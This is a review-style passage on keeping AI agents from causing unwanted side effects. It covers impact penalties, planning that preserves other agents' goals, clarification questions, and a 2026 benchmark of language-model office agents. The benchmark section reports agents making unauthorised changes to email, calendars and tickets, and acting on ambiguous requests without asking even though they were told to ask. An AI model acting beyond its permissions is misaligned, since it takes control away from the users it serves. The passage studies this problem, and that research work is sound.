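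The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble anything the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, usually 30 at a time, and found that five were enough to produce careful behaviour. They explain that very different goals often require the same things. Wedging the crate in a corner makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue random goals will often also protect its ability to pursue the goal the designer left unstated.

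In one of five small test environments, a person paces back and forth between the agent and its goal. An agent trained in the standard way went straight to the goal and bumped into the person, while one trained with the full method reached the goal without a collision. The full method also got the best result in the other four environments. A version that used the starting state as its baseline failed a test in which a pallet was moving towards a person, because it blocked the pallet when it should have let it arrive.

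If the penalty is too strong, the agent never finishes its task. In these environments, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can earn nothing more from any auxiliary reward. The fraction in the formula is then 1, and reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ, which is 0.33 when λ is 0.67 but −0.2 when λ is 1.2. The method also penalises gains in what the agent could achieve, and Krakovna and colleagues note that this can hinder useful changes.

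Later researchers developed both ideas. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) examines the agent's ability to complete future tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows scores other than Q-values and adjusts λ while the agent is running, with a guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

These penalties measure a change by the possibilities it closes off, not by how much anyone minds it. A flattened crop may grow back next year, so an agent that can wait loses few possibilities, but the farmer loses a year's income. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently, with weights learned from human feedback. This would help, but only by bringing back the judgements about outcomes that the penalty was meant to avoid.

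### What others can still do

A tall robot that puts something on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter people can't. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues use this example to argue that an agent should protect other agents' abilities as well as its own.

In one classical planning problem, a robot truck has to reach a factory. It leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. But the truck can clean up to three squares, and one plan that includes cleaning blocks only the beaver's way to the wood. The raccoon can still reach the fountain, but by a different path than it would have taken.

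Klassen and colleagues score a plan by the total weight of the goals that other agents could achieve before it but not after. If each weight is the probability that the next agent to act will have that goal, the plan with the lowest score is the least likely to block that agent's goal. Their planner finds such plans with a version of Keyder and Geffner's conversion that adds a penalty for every goal the plan blocks.

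They also tried simply changing as few facts as possible. Results for the truck and for a problem with floor tiles show why this isn't enough:

| Plan | Truck: unrequested changes | Truck: goals blocked | Tiles: unrequested changes | Tiles: goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Fewest unrequested changes | 13 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fewest goals blocked | not reported | 1 | not reported | 0 |

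In the tile problem, the plan with fewer changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. One small change can matter more to somebody else than several large ones. But protecting goals takes more computation. The truck's planning time rose from 0.5 to 38 seconds.

The planner needs a list of the goals that others might have, and it doesn't protect anything left off that list. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the listed goals could even make other goals harder to achieve. The method also assumes that the other agents wait until the robot has finished.

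### Asking for tea

People also leave things out of a goal because they expect the agent to follow a particular plan. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, give the example of a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea, expecting it to fetch a ladder and climb up to the good tea leaves. But the robot can't climb ladders, so it uses poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. It has achieved the stated goal, which would have been adequate if the robot had worked as the user expected.

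A stated goal can be called misaligned if the robot has some plan that achieves it but doesn't achieve everything the user wants. Misalignment therefore depends on the robot's abilities and surroundings as well as on the wording of the request. For example, if a user who wants good tea asks only for tea, the request is misaligned when the robot could bring bad tea, but fine when good tea is the only tea within reach.

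Asking "Is that all you want?" may not help, because the user can't imagine making tea without water and so would never think to specify it. The robot can instead ask about a particular fact, such as whether the user would mind tea made without water. To choose its questions, it takes a plan the user has suggested and works out what final state the user would expect from it, given their mistaken beliefs about the robot. That state must include the unstated parts of the goal.

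If the robot can bring about the whole expected state, it doesn't need to ask any questions. Otherwise, it asks about one fact at a time, starting with those it estimates will be most useful to know. For example, it can't reproduce the use of the ladder, so it needs to find out whether the user cares about the ladder or only about the tea. In this example, it asked an average of 4.2 questions.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. They deleted one condition from each goal and made the user's model of the robot inaccurate. In 13 of the problems, the robot asked no questions. In one about planetary rovers, it asked an average of about 29 questions, compared with 55 if it had asked about everything. The method saved few questions in problems about stacking blocks. The tests didn't involve real users, and the method assumes that the robot knows what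 the user wrongly believes and that the user answers correctly.

### Unrequested actions in office work

Language-model agents take requests in ordinary language and can act on them through tools such as email. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often they make changes the user hasn't authorised. The researchers wrote 201 tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of permitted changes. For example, a request to reply to a customer about an outage doesn't authorise a comment on the linked internal ticket. A program compared each list with everything the agent changed, except for minor bookkeeping.

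In 45 of the tasks, the request was ambiguous. The user might ask the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" when she has sent two with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, so any change it makes before asking counts as unauthorised.

Eleven models attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs in total. They achieved the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent. Five of the models show the range:

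| Model | Goal achieved | Unauthorised change | Acted on an ambiguous request without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 rate equally on goals achieved alone, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes nearly twice as often.

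Of the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change. This figure includes the ambiguous tasks, which had no goal conditions and so counted as successes whatever the agent did. Without them, the figure is 4.1 per cent. The study measures whether agents stayed within their permissions, not how much harm they did. That harm could range from none, for an extra comment on an internal ticket, to serious, for an email to the wrong customer.

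### Not knowing and not acting on what one knows

An agent may ignore a preference because it has no information about it, or because it doesn't use that information when choosing a plan. Imagine two delivery robots that both drive across a farmer's field. The first has no information about whether the farmer minds. The second would correctly answer that the farmer does mind, but it chooses routes only by the parcel's arrival and the driving costs. Telling the robots that the farmer minds could solve the problem for the first, if its score takes the farmer's wishes into account, but it wouldn't change the second robot's route, because that robot already has the information and doesn't use it to choose.

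In a note added to his essay in 2024, Yudkowsky says that his argument is about what an artificial agent would need to value, not what it would be unable to predict. A language model might correctly say that nobody wants their mother rescued by an explosion, but that judgement might not influence its choice of plan. The questions in Mechergui and Sreedharan's method address only a lack of knowledge, because their robot always pursues whatever goal it has inferred.

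In the office tasks, every model was told to ask for clarification if a request was ambiguous, but the models acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of the ambiguous runs. *Task Success Is Not Enough* suggests that they either failed to recognise the ambiguity or failed to follow the instruction, and the tasks don't clearly separate the two. The rate was 76.1 per cent where the item belonged to a thread, a recurring series or a group of linked tickets, but only 10.6 per cent where it stood largely alone. The instruction was the same in both cases, so failing to notice the ambiguity is probably part of the explanation, although the tasks also differed in other ways. A more direct test would ask the model how many emails fit the request before letting it act. If it answered "two" and then forwarded one without asking, it would have recognised the ambiguity but failed to follow the instruction.

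The wording of the task can also help distinguish the failures. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tests agents that manage software systems, contrasts its design with that of τ-bench, an earlier benchmark. τ-bench gives the agent an explicit policy and a clear request, so missing information is unlikely to explain a policy violation. The newer tests use harmless requests that don't specify whether the agent should act, on what, or how far it should go. An agent that oversteps there may have guessed wrong about what the user wanted.
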